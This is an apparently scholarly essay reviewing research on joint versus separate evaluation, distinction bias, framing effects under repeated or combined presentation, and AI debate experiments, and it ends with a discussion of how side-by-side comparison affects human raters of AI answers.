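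In every joint pair, one candidate had scored higher than the other, so employers always had a better reason than sex for choosing between them. The experiment doesn't show what happens when two candidates have equal records or records that are hard to compare, both of which are common in promotions. Bohnet and colleagues point out that firms usually compare applicants for junior jobs but decide on promotions one person at a time, and they recommend considering promotions together where possible. That seems sensible when there is a good measure of past performance, but their results are less informative when there isn't one.

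### Differences that fade after the choice

Hsee and Zhang retell a story, which Hsee first published in 2000, about a man choosing between two equally expensive loudspeaker models. One looked attractive and suited his furniture, while the other was ugly. A salesperson encouraged him to compare them in a soundproof room, where the ugly model sounded slightly but distinctly better, so he bought it. At home, the speakers' appearance annoyed him so much that he moved them to the basement.

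The man could hear the difference in the shop because he could switch between the two models. At home he had only one and nothing to compare its sound with, but he could still see that it was ugly. People who compare options tend to overestimate how much a difference between them will affect their happiness once they have only one. Hsee and Zhang call this distinction bias.

Let P(x) be the happiness that people predict from a value x when they compare several values, and E(x) the happiness they feel when they experience x alone. Distinction bias occurs when

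P(x₂) − P(x₁) > E(x₂) − E(x₁)

Hsee and Zhang expect P to rise steadily and E to look more like a step, because people can usually tell whether a single value is good or bad but not how good or bad it is. They therefore predict the bias for quantitative differences, where both values are on the same side of the step, as with salaries of $60,000 and $70,000. They don't predict it for qualitative differences, where one value is good and the other bad, as with an interesting job and a tedious one.

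In their first experiment, 249 students imagined that they had put together a book of their own poems and were selling it on campus. One group predicted how happy they would be with each of four sales figures. The other groups saw only one figure each. The average answers, from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy), were:

| Evaluation mode | No copies sold | 80 copies | 160 copies | 240 copies |
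|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1.66 | 3.34 | 6.26 | 8.54 |
| Separate | 2.18 | 7.14 | 7.57 | 7.86 |

Selling 240 copies instead of 80 added 5.2 points in joint evaluation and only 0.7 in separate evaluation. But selling 80 copies instead of none added 1.7 points in joint evaluation and almost 5 in separate evaluation, so comparison made people underestimate the difference between failure and modest success. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grade for the book, from A to D, the answers were almost the same in both modes, presumably because students know what grades mean.

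None of the participants had sold any books, so the experiment compares two sets of guesses. The joint group also gave four answers on one scale and may have spread them out to show their order. A rating of 3 for selling 80 copies might only mean that selling 240 would be much better.

In the second experiment, some of the 360 students actually read a list of 10 or 25 words, either positive ones such as "love" or negative ones such as "hatred", and then rated how they felt. Others, the joint group, compared all four lists and predicted how each would make them feel. The joint group expected 25 negative words to feel worse than 10 (3.33 against 4.00), but students who read one of these lists felt about the same after either (4.64 and 4.62). The joint group also wrongly expected 25 positive words to feel better than 10. They correctly predicted a gap of about 2 points between 10 negative and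 10 positive words. Students who heard about only one list and predicted how it would make them feel gave answers close to the real ratings, so the joint group's errors didn't come from prediction itself.

### Choosing the wrong chocolate

Hsee and Zhang's ratings could have been misleading if people used the scale differently when they saw all four lists, so their third experiment included a real choice. They asked 243 students in China to write about an event in their lives while eating a chocolate. Students could write about a failure and eat a 15 g chocolate, or write about a success and eat a 5 g one. Of those choosing for themselves, 65% picked the failure and the larger chocolate. The same share of those choosing for other students picked it too, although they knew that the others would never hear about the alternative.

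Two more groups each received one of these combinations without choosing. Those who wrote about a success rated the whole experience at 2.41 on a scale from −4 to 4, and those who wrote about a failure rated it at −0.71. The size of the chocolate made no detectable difference to how much they enjoyed it, though students choosing for others had expected the larger one to add 2.2 points.

Students who chose for themselves were also happier if they picked the success (2.61 against 0.09), but different kinds of people may have made the two choices. The groups that had no choice are better evidence that most students picked the option that would make people less happy.

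It is less clear that distinction bias caused the mistake. Students choosing for themselves predicted that writing about a success would feel 3.1 points better than writing about a failure, and that the larger chocolate would add only 1.3 points over the smaller one. By their own predictions, they would feel better with the success and the smaller chocolate, yet most chose the failure and the larger one. They had overestimated the effect of the chocolate, but not by enough to explain their choice.

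Lay rationalism, people's tendency to favour attributes that look like sound economic reasons, may also have made the larger chocolate attractive. Hsee and Zhang describe a related study in which most people said they would choose a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a small one shaped like a heart, although most thought they would enjoy the heart more. They argue that lay rationalism doesn't explain their own result, because 66% of another 33 students predicted that the failure and larger chocolate would make others happier. That is reasonable evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the predictions about each part.

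The same pattern appeared in a study with pictures and noise. People chose a quieter noise with a picture of an ugly adult over a louder noise with a picture of a cute baby, but among people who experienced only one of the combinations, those who got the baby and the louder noise were happier.

*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the distinction bias experiments. It reproduced the poem-book result: people who compared sales figures overestimated how much difference selling 160 copies instead of 80, or 240 instead of 160, would make to their happiness. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of replication studies, records the replication of Hsee and Zhang as mixed, so the other experiment presumably gave a less clear result. Everyone in the poem-book experiment imagined the outcome, so its replication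 supports the claim that the two modes produce different predictions, but it is weaker evidence that the separate predictions match what people later feel.

Even if they do match, happiness isn't the only thing people want from a choice. The man with the loudspeakers might want to hear a recording as accurately as possible, whether or not he notices the improvement. Owners also still make some comparisons. Someone with a small house may be content until her neighbour builds a bigger one. Hsee and Zhang accept this, and claim only that living with a choice is usually closer to separate evaluation than choosing is.

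Distinction bias can also affect people who study decisions. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler observed in 1986 that consumers judging whether something is fair rarely compare it with other cases, whereas theorists routinely do. Theorists may therefore give too much weight to features that stand out only in a comparison. Anyone who reads about the two dictionaries or the two ice creams is in the same position, because descriptions of the experiments always show both options.

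### Who decides what people compare?

Sunstein (2018) argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable. He thinks it is far too simple to consider joint evaluation more reliable because it provides more information, as some people do. In separate evaluation, people may neglect something important because they can't judge it. In joint evaluation, they may give too much weight to an attribute that hardly affects their experience, or the contrast between two particular options may distort their judgment.

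Sunstein adds that other people can exploit these weaknesses in both modes. The vendor with the overfilled 5 oz cup does better if customers can't see the larger serving next door. The shop with the ugly loudspeakers does better if customers compare the sound in a soundproof room, where they can't see the furniture. A charity with low overhead but little impact would rather appeal to donors on its own.

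A seller who prefers joint evaluation can also choose what goes next to the product. A mediocre camera looks good beside a bad one, and a small advantage in picture quality looks more important if it is the only difference on the label. Customers may have accurate information and still reach the judgment the seller wanted. Being able to compare options is therefore little reassurance unless they also know why they were shown that alternative.

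Under the right circumstances, Sunstein would prefer "global evaluation", roughly judging with all the relevant options and attributes in view, though he recognises that this often isn't feasible. A wider comparison would help with a misleading pair, because a seller would have less control over what people see. It wouldn't necessarily help with distinction bias. Someone who compares every loudspeaker in the shop may notice even more small differences that won't matter once she has just one of them at home.

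Sunstein concludes that the right mode depends on the purpose of the decision, such as making consumers better off, preventing discrimination or deterring wrongdoing. He thinks joint evaluation is often better in law and policy. A jury that sets damages for one case, for instance, may have little idea whether the amount is proportionate to awards for worse offences. But he thinks separate evaluation can sometimes stop a feature from getting too much weight.

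### Can comparison distort what people want?

In *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, Jian (2025) turns the worry about contrast into an objection to comparativism, his name for a standard view in the theory of rational choice. On this view, a person's preferences ultimately rest on comparisons between options, and these comparisons determine what it is rational for her to choose.

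His main example is Chad, who has to choose between his marriage and a new relationship. When Chad thinks about each on its own, he cherishes his marriage and doesn't find the new relationship appealing. When he compares them, the new relationship seems charmingly quirky next to his mundane marriage, so he leaves. Once he no longer has the marriage to compare it with, the new relationship loses its charm.

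In another example, a snob wants a car expensive enough to be a status symbol. A Jaguar seems expensive enough next to a very cheap Kia, but not on its own. The contrast can reverse his ranking of the cars by making the Jaguar's price seem to pass the point at which he starts to care about it. Exaggerating every difference between the cars by the same proportion would leave his ranking unchanged.

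Jian considers choices that people can't undo and assumes that people don't foresee how their feelings will change. He sees two problems with relying on comparison in such cases. People misjudge the features of the option they choose, and they are likely to be disappointed once they stop thinking about the one they rejected.

The usual tests of rationality don't detect either problem. Suppose Chad could also lose both relationships, which he would like least. When he compares the options, he ranks the new relationship first, the marriage second and losing both third. This ranking is complete and consistent, even though a contrast effect determines which option comes first.

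A defender of comparativism could say that only comparisons free of such distortion count. Jian replies that a rational choice should make sense from a person's own point of view, including any mistakes, and Chad's point of view at the time favours the new relationship. The defender could instead accept Chad's choice as rational and add that the new relationship still looks better whenever he remembers his marriage. But that would require Chad to keep judging his life against something he can no longer have. Jian compares this to worrying about sunk costs, and notes that Chad's disappointment may make him want to undo the choice.

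Jian claims that comparativists haven't shown why comparisons should take priority over separate judgments when the two conflict. He doesn't conclude that people should always rely on separate judgments.

One objection is that separate judgments also depend on a reference point, as Hsee and Zhang accept. The snob who considers the Jaguar alone needs some idea of what counts as expensive, perhaps from the cars his colleagues drive. If they all drove old Kias, the Jaguar would seem expensive even with no other car in the showroom. Jian accepts that separate judgments can be defective, but replies that the rival option at least does not distort them.

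Joint judgments are not necessarily more accurate than separate ones. It depends on whether the rival option or the person's usual reference point is a better guide to what matters. A status symbol should be judged against what other people drive, and a status-conscious buyer's usual reference point may be closer to that than a Kia in a showroom. For ice cream, the separate judgment is distorted because people judge the amount against the size of the cup, which is irrelevant.

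This reply is less effective against the argument about disappointment. People usually go on living among the same norms, often long after a rejected option has gone from their lives. The snob will see his colleagues' cars every morning and may never think about the Kia again. If he will keep comparing the Jaguar with their cars, he has a good reason to make that comparison when he chooses. The argument is weaker when the separate reference point is also temporary, like the ice cream cup.

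Jian's examples are invented, and the psychological research he relies on shows that contrast can change judgments of an object's features, but not how often it leads people to choose something they later regret. Jian recognises that a rival can also improve someone's knowledge of an option, and he treats this as a separate effect, but the two can be hard to tell apart. A buyer who thinks a Jaguar is more expensive after seeing a Kia may have been misled by the contrast, or may have learned that cars can be much cheaper than she thought.

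### When should people compare?

When an independent standard exists, it should be used to choose between the two modes. Bohnet and colleagues checked employers' choices against round 2 scores, and joint evaluation did better. Hsee and Zhang recommend that a college compare applicants side by side if it wants those with the greatest academic potential. A college that keeps records could test this by checking whether joint or separate ratings better predict its students' results.

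Many choices have no such standard. It then helps to ask which attribute gains weight in the comparison and whether it matters for the purpose of the choice. Someone who needs a music dictionary benefits from more entries, so she has good reason to change her mind when she learns that the torn copy has twice as many. But if she can hear that one pair of loudspeakers sounds better only by switching back and forth, the difference is a poor reason to buy the ugly pair for her living room. The same difference could be decisive for a sound engineer who compares recordings for a living.

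If the purpose is to enjoy the chosen option, it also matters whether the person will be comparing it with others when she uses it. Hsee and Zhang suggest that a shopper should try one pair of loudspeakers, write down her impression and take a break before trying the other pair in a different room. They expect this to predict her enjoyment at home better than switching between the two, although they didn't test it. She should compare dresses side by side when buying one for a party where guests will compare outfits, because how the dress looks next to others will affect how much she enjoys wearing it.

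This advice applies only when the chooser's experience is what matters. A donor will usually remember giving to one charity and may feel just as good about it whether it saved two lives or five. She still has reason to compare charities, because the difference affects the people who need help even if she never notices it.

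## Does showing people both framings remove the framing effect?

Comparing two charities can show a donor a real difference between them. Two framings of one operation, however, describe the same facts, so one might expect the framing effect to disappear once people see both.

Showing people both framings usually reduces the framing effect but doesn't remove it. People who see both answer more consistently than they would if the effect were at full strength, but many still respond to the wording. Others are consistent only because they repeat an answer that was influenced by the first wording they saw.

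Researchers have shown people both framings in several ways, which are easy to confuse:

- In repeated presentation, the same person meets the two framings at different times. A patient hears on Monday that 90% of people survive an operation and says how willing she is to have it. On Thursday she hears that 10% die, and she answers again.
- In side-by-side presentation, both versions of the question appear together, and she answers both.
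- In a combined description, she reads that 90 out of 100 people survive and 10 die, and she answers once.
- With opposing advocates, one doctor argues for the operation and another argues against it. Each picks the wording that suits the argument, and each also adds reasons.

Repeated and side-by-side presentation give researchers two answers from each person, so they can check whether the answers match. A combined description gives only one answer per person, which researchers have to compare with the answers of people who saw a single framing. When people hear opposing advocates, they may change their minds because of the arguments rather than the wording.

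### Meeting the framings at different times

Many of these experiments use the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman introduced in 1981. Participants imagine that experts expect a disease to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes. In the survival version, one programme will save 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the mortality version, 400 people will certainly die under one programme, and under the other there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. The two versions describe the same outcomes, but most people choose the sure programme in the survival version and the gamble in the mortality version. The usual explanation is that people avoid risks when they think about gains and take them when they think about losses.

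Frisch's *True and Pseudo Framing Effects* (1989) was an early test of whether one person would answer the two versions of a problem differently. She gave 31 students nine pairs of problems on a computer and never showed the two versions of a problem back to back. Their answers differed significantly between versions for eight of the nine pairs. In the disease problem, students rated their preference from 1 (definitely the sure programme) to 10 (definitely the gamble). The average was 4.4 for the survival version and 6.4 for the mortality version, and 65% of students treated the two versions differently.

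LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, asked for choices instead of ratings and left more time between the versions. Their 292 Princeton students met the two versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with unrelated tasks in between and different names for the programmes. The students also voted twice between two political candidates, about 25 minutes apart. The candidates' policies stayed the same, but a different candidate represented the status quo each time. The results were:

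| Problem | Gap between groups on their first answers | Same choice both times | Switched as framing predicts | Switched the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 32 points | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| Candidates | 16 points | 62% | 22% | 16% |

The gap in first answers is between different people, as in an ordinary framing experiment. In the disease problem, 25% of students who first saw the survival version chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who first saw the mortality version, a gap of 32 points. When the same students answered both versions, the gap was only 14 points, because 21% switched as predicted and 7% switched the other way. In the candidates problem, the gap fell from 16 points to about 5. Seeing both framings more than halved the measured effect in both problems but didn't remove it.

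The 72% consistency rate should also be compared with the rate expected if seeing one version had no effect on students' answers to the other. Based on their first answers, about 47% would have made the same choice twice (0.25 × 0.57 + 0.75 × 0.43).

Frisch's students look much less consistent, probably because of her response scale. A student who moves from 3 to 5 on a ten-point scale has treated the versions differently but might still have chosen the sure programme both times. The results of the two studies are therefore closer than 65% and 28% suggest.

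LeBoeuf and Shafir also measured need for cognition, how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. On the disease problem, 79% of students high in need for cognition were consistent, compared with 65% of the others. But the wording affected both groups' first answers equally. In a separate experiment with 365 students and seven problems, asking people to justify their choices didn't generally reduce framing effects. Thinking harder seems to help only when people have a second framing to check against the first.

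Stanovich and West reported in 1998 that people with greater cognitive ability were better at avoiding framing effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that those participants had seen both versions, so the study shows that ability goes with consistency, not that able people resist the first framing they meet. Even the link with consistency seems to depend on memory. In *A New Look at Framing Effects* (2002), Levin, Gaeth and colleagues held two sessions a week apart, and according to LeBoeuf and Shafir, need for cognition then made no difference to how often people's answers changed with the wording.

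### Do people notice that the framings are equivalent?

Researchers have usually assumed that people who notice the connection between the two versions will make their answers match, so they have tried to hide the connection with delays and unrelated questions. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018) tested this assumption in three experiments in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*. They found framing effects even without delays or disguise, and no convincing evidence that hiding the connection made the effects easier to detect.

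Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, reached a similar conclusion with 89 students. Half of them saw both versions of the disease problem on the same page, and the other half saw them on separate pages. The layout made no significant difference, although the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Across both layouts, 62% of students chose the sure programme in the survival version and 34% in the mortality version.

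Lambdin and Shaffer also report the answers to whichever version each student saw first. Subtracting these from the totals gives the answers to the version that came second:

| Answers | Sure programme, survival version | Sure programme, mortality version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version seen first | 76% | 27% | 49 points |
| Version seen second | 48% | 40% | 8 points |
| All answers | 62% | 34% | 28 points |

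The wording had lost most of its effect by the second version. If students had ignored their earlier answers, the second row would have looked like the first. If they had all repeated their earlier answers, 76% would have chosen the sure programme in the mortality version and 27% in the survival version, because the students had swapped versions. The actual figures fall in between, so students seem to have responded partly to the new wording and partly to their earlier answers. Each figure for a single position comes from only about 45 students, and students who saw both versions on one page could have gone back and changed an answer.

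The same students also chose between two lotteries in two equivalent versions of a problem, and most of them clearly missed the equivalence. In each lottery, the colour of a marble drawn from a jar determined the prize. In one version, a table showed that one lottery paid at least as much as the other for every colour, and 96% chose it. In the other version, the researchers merged colours with the same prize, which left the odds of every payment unchanged but made the better lottery harder to recognise, and only 33% chose it. At least 56 of the 89 students must therefore have picked the better lottery in one version and the worse lottery in the other, although they could have copied their answer from one version to the other.

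To find out how obvious the studies' purpose was, Lambdin and Shaffer asked another 72 students to guess the researchers' hypothesis. They accepted any answer suggesting that rewording might affect people's choices. By this lenient standard, 32% guessed correctly for the disease problem and 3% for the lotteries. These figures don't directly measure how many people notice that the two framings are equivalent, because a student could work out that saving 200 out of 600 people means letting 400 die without guessing why a psychologist would ask about it.

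After her students had answered all the problems, Frisch showed them both versions of each one together and asked whether people should treat them the same way. Only 10% thought that the two versions of the disease problem called for different answers. Most students, then, could recognise the equivalence when asked, but this hadn't stopped them from giving different answers earlier.

For some of the other problems, students thought that their different answers were justified. In one problem, someone develops tennis elbow after either paying $300 to join a tennis club or not paying. Most students expected to play more often if they had paid, and most thought that the payment should make a difference, although economists would call it a sunk cost. Frisch called this a pseudo framing effect, because people think that the two situations really differ. The disease problem produced a true framing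 effect, because people gave different answers to versions that they themselves considered equivalent. Showing people both versions can correct a true framing effect by their own standards, but they have no inconsistency to correct when the effect is a pseudo framing effect.

### Putting both framings on the same page

In a larger experiment, reported in the conference poster *Framing, Fast and Slow*, Lawson, Larrick and colleagues (2021) compared showing people both versions of a problem together with showing them the versions at least a day apart. The 1,846 participants each had two sessions. One group answered one version of every problem in each session. The other group answered both versions of half the problems in each session, with the two versions side by side. One problem asked how healthy a man was, and described him as getting either 80% of his calories from food other than dessert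 or 20% from dessert.

People who saw both versions together were significantly more consistent. Lawson and colleagues also varied how quickly people had to decide. Among people who saw both versions together, those who were rushed were less consistent than those who worked at their own pace, but those who were slowed down were no more consistent. People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether someone checks an intuitive answer before giving it, were more consistent in general, and their advantage was larger when the versions appeared together. This fits LeBoeuf and Shafir's finding, since a reflective person can use the second version as a check only if she has the first in mind. But the experiment's six kinds of problem included decoys and joint-separate reversals, so not all of the improvement concerns framing in the strict sense.

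Lawson and colleagues then studied why the answers had become more consistent by putting the two versions of a risky choice on the same page and varying which came first. When the version about gains came first, people were more likely to choose the sure option in both. They concluded that people focus on the first version they read and then make their second answer agree with it. They found no sign that people combined the two versions into a better understanding of the choice.

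Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wouldn't push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Barak-Corren and colleagues (2018), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right*, found that people gave more consistent judgments when they considered the two dilemmas together. But the facts differ between these dilemmas, unlike between two framings of the same choice. Many people think it matters whether someone uses a person's body to stop a trolley, and on that view the different answers were right. If people drop the distinction only because it looks inconsistent when they see the dilemmas together, their judgments may have become less accurate.

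### Why consistent answers can still be framed answers

The order effect that Lawson and colleagues found shows that people can give the same answer to both versions and still be influenced by the wording. Suppose, using LeBoeuf and Shafir's percentages, that 100 people see the survival version of the disease problem first and 25 choose the gamble, while another 100 see the mortality version first and 57 choose it. Each person then sees the other version and repeats their earlier choice.

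Everyone now gives the same answer to both versions. The gamble gets 82 of the 200 choices (41%) in each, so a researcher who compares the two versions will find no framing effect. But people who saw the mortality version first are still 32 percentage points more likely to choose the gamble, the same difference as if nobody had seen the second version.

Levin, Johnson and Davis (1987), in *How information frame influences risky decisions*, gave people a series of gambles in three booklets. One booklet stated the probability of winning, another the probability of losing, and the third both. In the first booklet each person received, the wording significantly affected whether they accepted the gambles. When the researchers compared each person's answers across all three booklets, they found no significant effect. They concluded that the effect of the first framing had persisted after the wording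 changed, not that people had overcome the framing.

LeBoeuf and Shafir interpret their own result in much the same way. They call the consistency of their more thoughtful students something of an artefact, because these students avoided contradicting themselves but were still influenced by the first framing. Consistency still has some value. A patient who notices that she wants an operation when she thinks about survival but refuses it when she thinks about death has learned that her preference is unstable, and she might then ask for more information. But if she just sticks with her first answer, the second framing hasn't helped her much.

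People can also give consistent answers because one wording outweighs the other. A patient may find a 10% chance of death so frightening that she refuses the operation whether she reads about death first or last, just as she would if she had read only about death. Besides checking whether answers match, researchers therefore need to vary the order to see whether people carry over their first answer, and add groups who see only one framing to see whether one wording dominates.

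Neither check shows which answer is correct. In the disease problem, all the options save 200 people on average, so the choice depends on how someone feels about risk. Frisch asked which answer shows what a person really prefers if she answers two versions differently but agrees that they are equivalent. An answer halfway between the two isn't necessarily more accurate than either. It would help to measure people's attitudes to risk separately and check which answer fits them, as Lawson and colleagues suggest for future work.

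### Giving both numbers in one description

A description that combines both wordings avoids the problem of repeated answers, because people answer only once. But they may still give more weight to one wording.

In Levin and colleagues' first booklets, people evaluated the gambles most favourably when they read only the probability of winning and least favourably when they read only the probability of losing. Those who read both fell in between. Reading both therefore seems to have weakened the effect of each wording, at least for people who had not yet answered under a different wording.

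Showing both framings could be useful to doctors. LeBoeuf and Shafir mention that McNeil, Pauker and Tversky had some success with it in a 1988 study of medical decisions. LeBoeuf and Shafir found a large framing effect when they asked students to choose between surgery and radiation for cancer. Of the students who saw survival rates, 27% chose radiation, compared with 51% of those who saw mortality rates.

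In a later trial, one framing dominated when people saw both. In *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding and Hypothetical Treatment Choices* (Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues, 2002), 451 people waiting for jury duty saw graphs of how many patients survived over time, how many died, or both. People who saw only the mortality graphs were less likely to prefer preventive surgery than people in either of the other groups, and they understood the information less well. The group that saw both resembled the group that saw only survival. The survival graphs may have dominated because they were easier to read, which would be a good reason to rely on them.

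For the disease problem, a combined description may also change what people think the numbers mean. Mandel argued in 2014 that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, which makes the sure programme better than if exactly 200 were saved. If people likewise take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the sure programme is worse than if exactly 400 died. The two versions are then not equivalent, so people have a reason to answer them differently. Stating that 200 people will live and the other 400 will die rules out both readings. A framing effect could therefore disappear because the combined description removes an ambiguity, even if people still react more strongly to deaths than to survivors.

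A doctor who says that 90 out of 100 patients survive and 10 die gives patients both numbers without relying on them to subtract. That is a sensible default, but patients may still not know whether 90% survival is good for this operation.

### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

A patient who doesn't know whether 90% is a good survival rate may look for a clue in how the doctor puts it. Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* uses a similar case as its central example, in which people like a treatment more when they read about survival than when they read about mortality. Two logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different evidence if speakers tend to use them in different situations. The preference may therefore be reasonable, although psychologists have often considered it irrational because the descriptions are equivalent.

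McKenzie and colleagues describe research on how people choose between equivalent descriptions. If a 4 oz container holds 2 oz of liquid, speakers are more likely to call it half empty if it used to be full than if it used to be empty. They are also more likely to describe a new treatment by its survival rate if more patients survive with it than with the old one. Listeners draw inferences from these choices. They think a treatment is relatively effective when they hear its survival rate, and that a project is behind schedule when they hear how much time the team has spent rather than how much is left.

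An invented example shows how much a listener could learn. Suppose that half of all new treatments are better than the usual one. Doctors describe 80% of the better treatments by their survival rates, but only 30% of the worse ones. When a patient hears a survival rate, the probability that the treatment is better than usual is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

If she hears a mortality rate instead, the probability is about 0.22. She knows in both cases that 90% of patients survive, but the wording gives her a clue about whether other treatments do better. If a hospital requires doctors always to give both rates, the clue disappears and the probability goes back to 0.5.

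Leong and colleagues tested this idea in 2017 with descriptions of a basketball player, using the same method as the hiring experiment on options as information. People who read the percentage of shots he made inferred a lower average for other players than people who read the percentage he missed. The researchers then gave these inferred averages to new participants, who all read the same neutral description of a player. They rated him more highly when the averages came from people who had read about shots made, so the inferences alone were enough to reproduce the framing effect. McKenzie and colleagues add that preventing listeners from making these inferences weakened the effect, which suggests that inference is a cause but perhaps not the only one.

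This is another reason framing effects might shrink when people see both framings. A leaflet with both rates doesn't reveal which one the doctor would have chosen, so readers have less to infer. The effect may therefore shrink without readers becoming any more rational. Aczel and colleagues likewise think their results favour accounts in which the two parts of a framing task aren't identical, and they question whether the task is a good measure of rational consistency.

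In most framing experiments, however, the researcher assigns the wording at random, so it contains no information about the treatment. Participants don't know this and may apply a habit that works well in ordinary conversation. The habit also works badly with speakers who want to mislead. A clinic that earns money from an operation will probably quote the survival rate however good the alternatives are, and a patient who knows this should ignore the clue. To compare the operation with other treatments, she would do better to ask for their survival rates than to guess from the doctor's wording. Giving her those rates along with both framings would replace the clue with more reliable information.

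### Listening to opposing advocates

In politics, people usually know that speakers choose their words to persuade, and they often hear an opponent describe the issue differently. But opponents seldom restate the same number in different terms. One may describe a rally by an extremist group as a matter of free speech, and the other as a threat to public safety. These are different considerations, and someone can reasonably change her mind after hearing the one she hadn't thought of. Druckman (2001) reviewed the research on political framing and concluded that people sometimes respond to frames incompetently but mostly use them in a competent and well-reasoned way.

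Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, objected that most experiments had exposed people to only one side. They asked people about issues such as government spending on the poor, after presenting arguments for one side, the other or both. People who heard one side tended to move towards it. People who heard both were more likely to take the position that fitted their general political values. This is a better result than people merely giving the same answer twice, because the researchers had measured those values separately. But it doesn't show that their opinions were correct, since people may not be able to work out from their values what a policy will do.

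Hearing both sides doesn't guarantee a balanced judgment. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman varied how often people met competing frames and how strong the frames were, meaning how persuasive other people had found them. Strength mattered more than repetition, and when a strong frame competed with a weak one, the strong one tended to prevail. That is desirable if the strong frame is persuasive because it raises an important point, but a misleading frame can also be persuasive.

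Researchers have run similar experiments with AI systems. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. In consultancy, the judge hears from a single AI adviser, which may be arguing for the right or the wrong answer. Consultancy resembles separate evaluation because the judge hears only one case, whereas a judge in a debate can compare two.

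Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Much of this improvement could have come from hearing about the story, so consultancy is the fairer comparison. Judges were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

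Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all tasks when the researchers randomly assigned the consultant an answer to defend. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone on reading tasks where the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but results on the other tasks were mixed. Random assignment makes consultancy look worse than ordinary advice because the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the AI systems choose which answer to defend, and the judges were still less likely to accept a wrong answer after a debate than after a consultancy.

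People in those experiments had no particular stake in the answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) examined a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two AI advisers on opposite sides or only one adviser. Judges who heard a debate were about 10 percentage points more accurate, and the improvement was larger for judges with mainstream beliefs than for sceptics.

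These results are encouraging for debate, but they don't show that seeing two framings caused the improvement. A debate also gives the judge more evidence, and each debater can point out mistakes in the other's case. A false claim may sound convincing until an opponent quotes the passage that contradicts it. To separate these causes, researchers could have two AI advisers write their cases independently and show both to the judge without rebuttals. They could then compare how accurate the judge is in this setup, after a full debate, and after hearing a single adviser who provides the same amount of evidence.

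## Does side-by-side comparison help human raters judge AI outputs?

The judges in the debate experiments read two cases written in response to each other. Most people who rate AI outputs have the simpler task of scoring or comparing answers that models wrote independently. Seeing a second answer should help raters when it reveals a difference that matters, but mislead them when it draws their attention to one that doesn't. In experiments, human raters often reach different verdicts when they compare answers side by side than when they score them separately, but the experiments don't show which format makes raters more accurate.

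### What a second answer should change

The evaluability hypothesis predicts that comparison adds weight to attributes that are hard to judge alone. For AI outputs, the clearest example is completeness. A reader can tell whether an answer is friendly, but she won't notice a missing step unless she knows it should be there. Length and confidence may work similarly. A 200-word answer is neither long nor short by itself, but it looks thorough next to a 100-word one. A hedged answer can seem sensibly cautious alone but evasive next to a confident one.

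Suppose someone asks how to get mould off bathroom tiles. Answer A gives the steps in a rather curt tone and warns against mixing bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. Answer B gives the same steps in a warmer tone, without the warning. A rater scoring out of ten thinks B's tone is worth 1 point more than A's. She would give A 2 extra points for the warning if she saw that only A had it. When she reads one answer at a time, the warning adds only half a point, because she doesn't notice that it's missing from B.

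B therefore leads by 0.5 points in separate evaluation, and A leads by 1 point in joint evaluation. These invented numbers satisfy the reversal inequality, since B's lead in tone (1 point) falls between A's lead in completeness in separate evaluation (0.5) and in joint evaluation (2). Here joint evaluation gives the better result, because the warning could keep someone out of hospital.

Suppose A's warning is replaced with a tip to add vinegar to the bleach. The mixture produces toxic chlorine gas, but a rater who doesn't know that may take the tip for another useful detail that B lacks. Her scores would then be the same as before, so B would still win in separate evaluation, but joint evaluation would lead her to choose A, the dangerous answer.

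Comparing two answers side by side shows a rater which claims appear in only one of them, but not which claims are true. It is more useful for judging accuracy when the answers contradict each other. If one answer gives ten minutes as the time to leave bleach on and the other gives ten hours, she knows at least one is wrong and can look it up. If both wrongly recommend vinegar, seeing the second answer may only make her more confident in the mistake.

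The effect of seeing a second answer should also depend on what the rater knows. A chemist would notice the vinegar in either format. An ordinary rater with a checklist of what a good answer should cover could spot the missing warning without seeing A. Comparison should therefore have its largest effects, good and bad, on raters who have neither expertise nor a checklist.

### Ratings against rankings

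Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether people's ratings of single answers imply the same preferences as their direct comparisons. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the same answers in pairs and said which was better or that they were equal. The researchers then turned the ratings into preferences, so that an answer rated 5 beat an answer rated 4. For 500 pairs, the results were:

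| Preferences from ratings and from direct comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both were ties | 13.3% |
| One was a tie and the other wasn't | 45.0% |
| They favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

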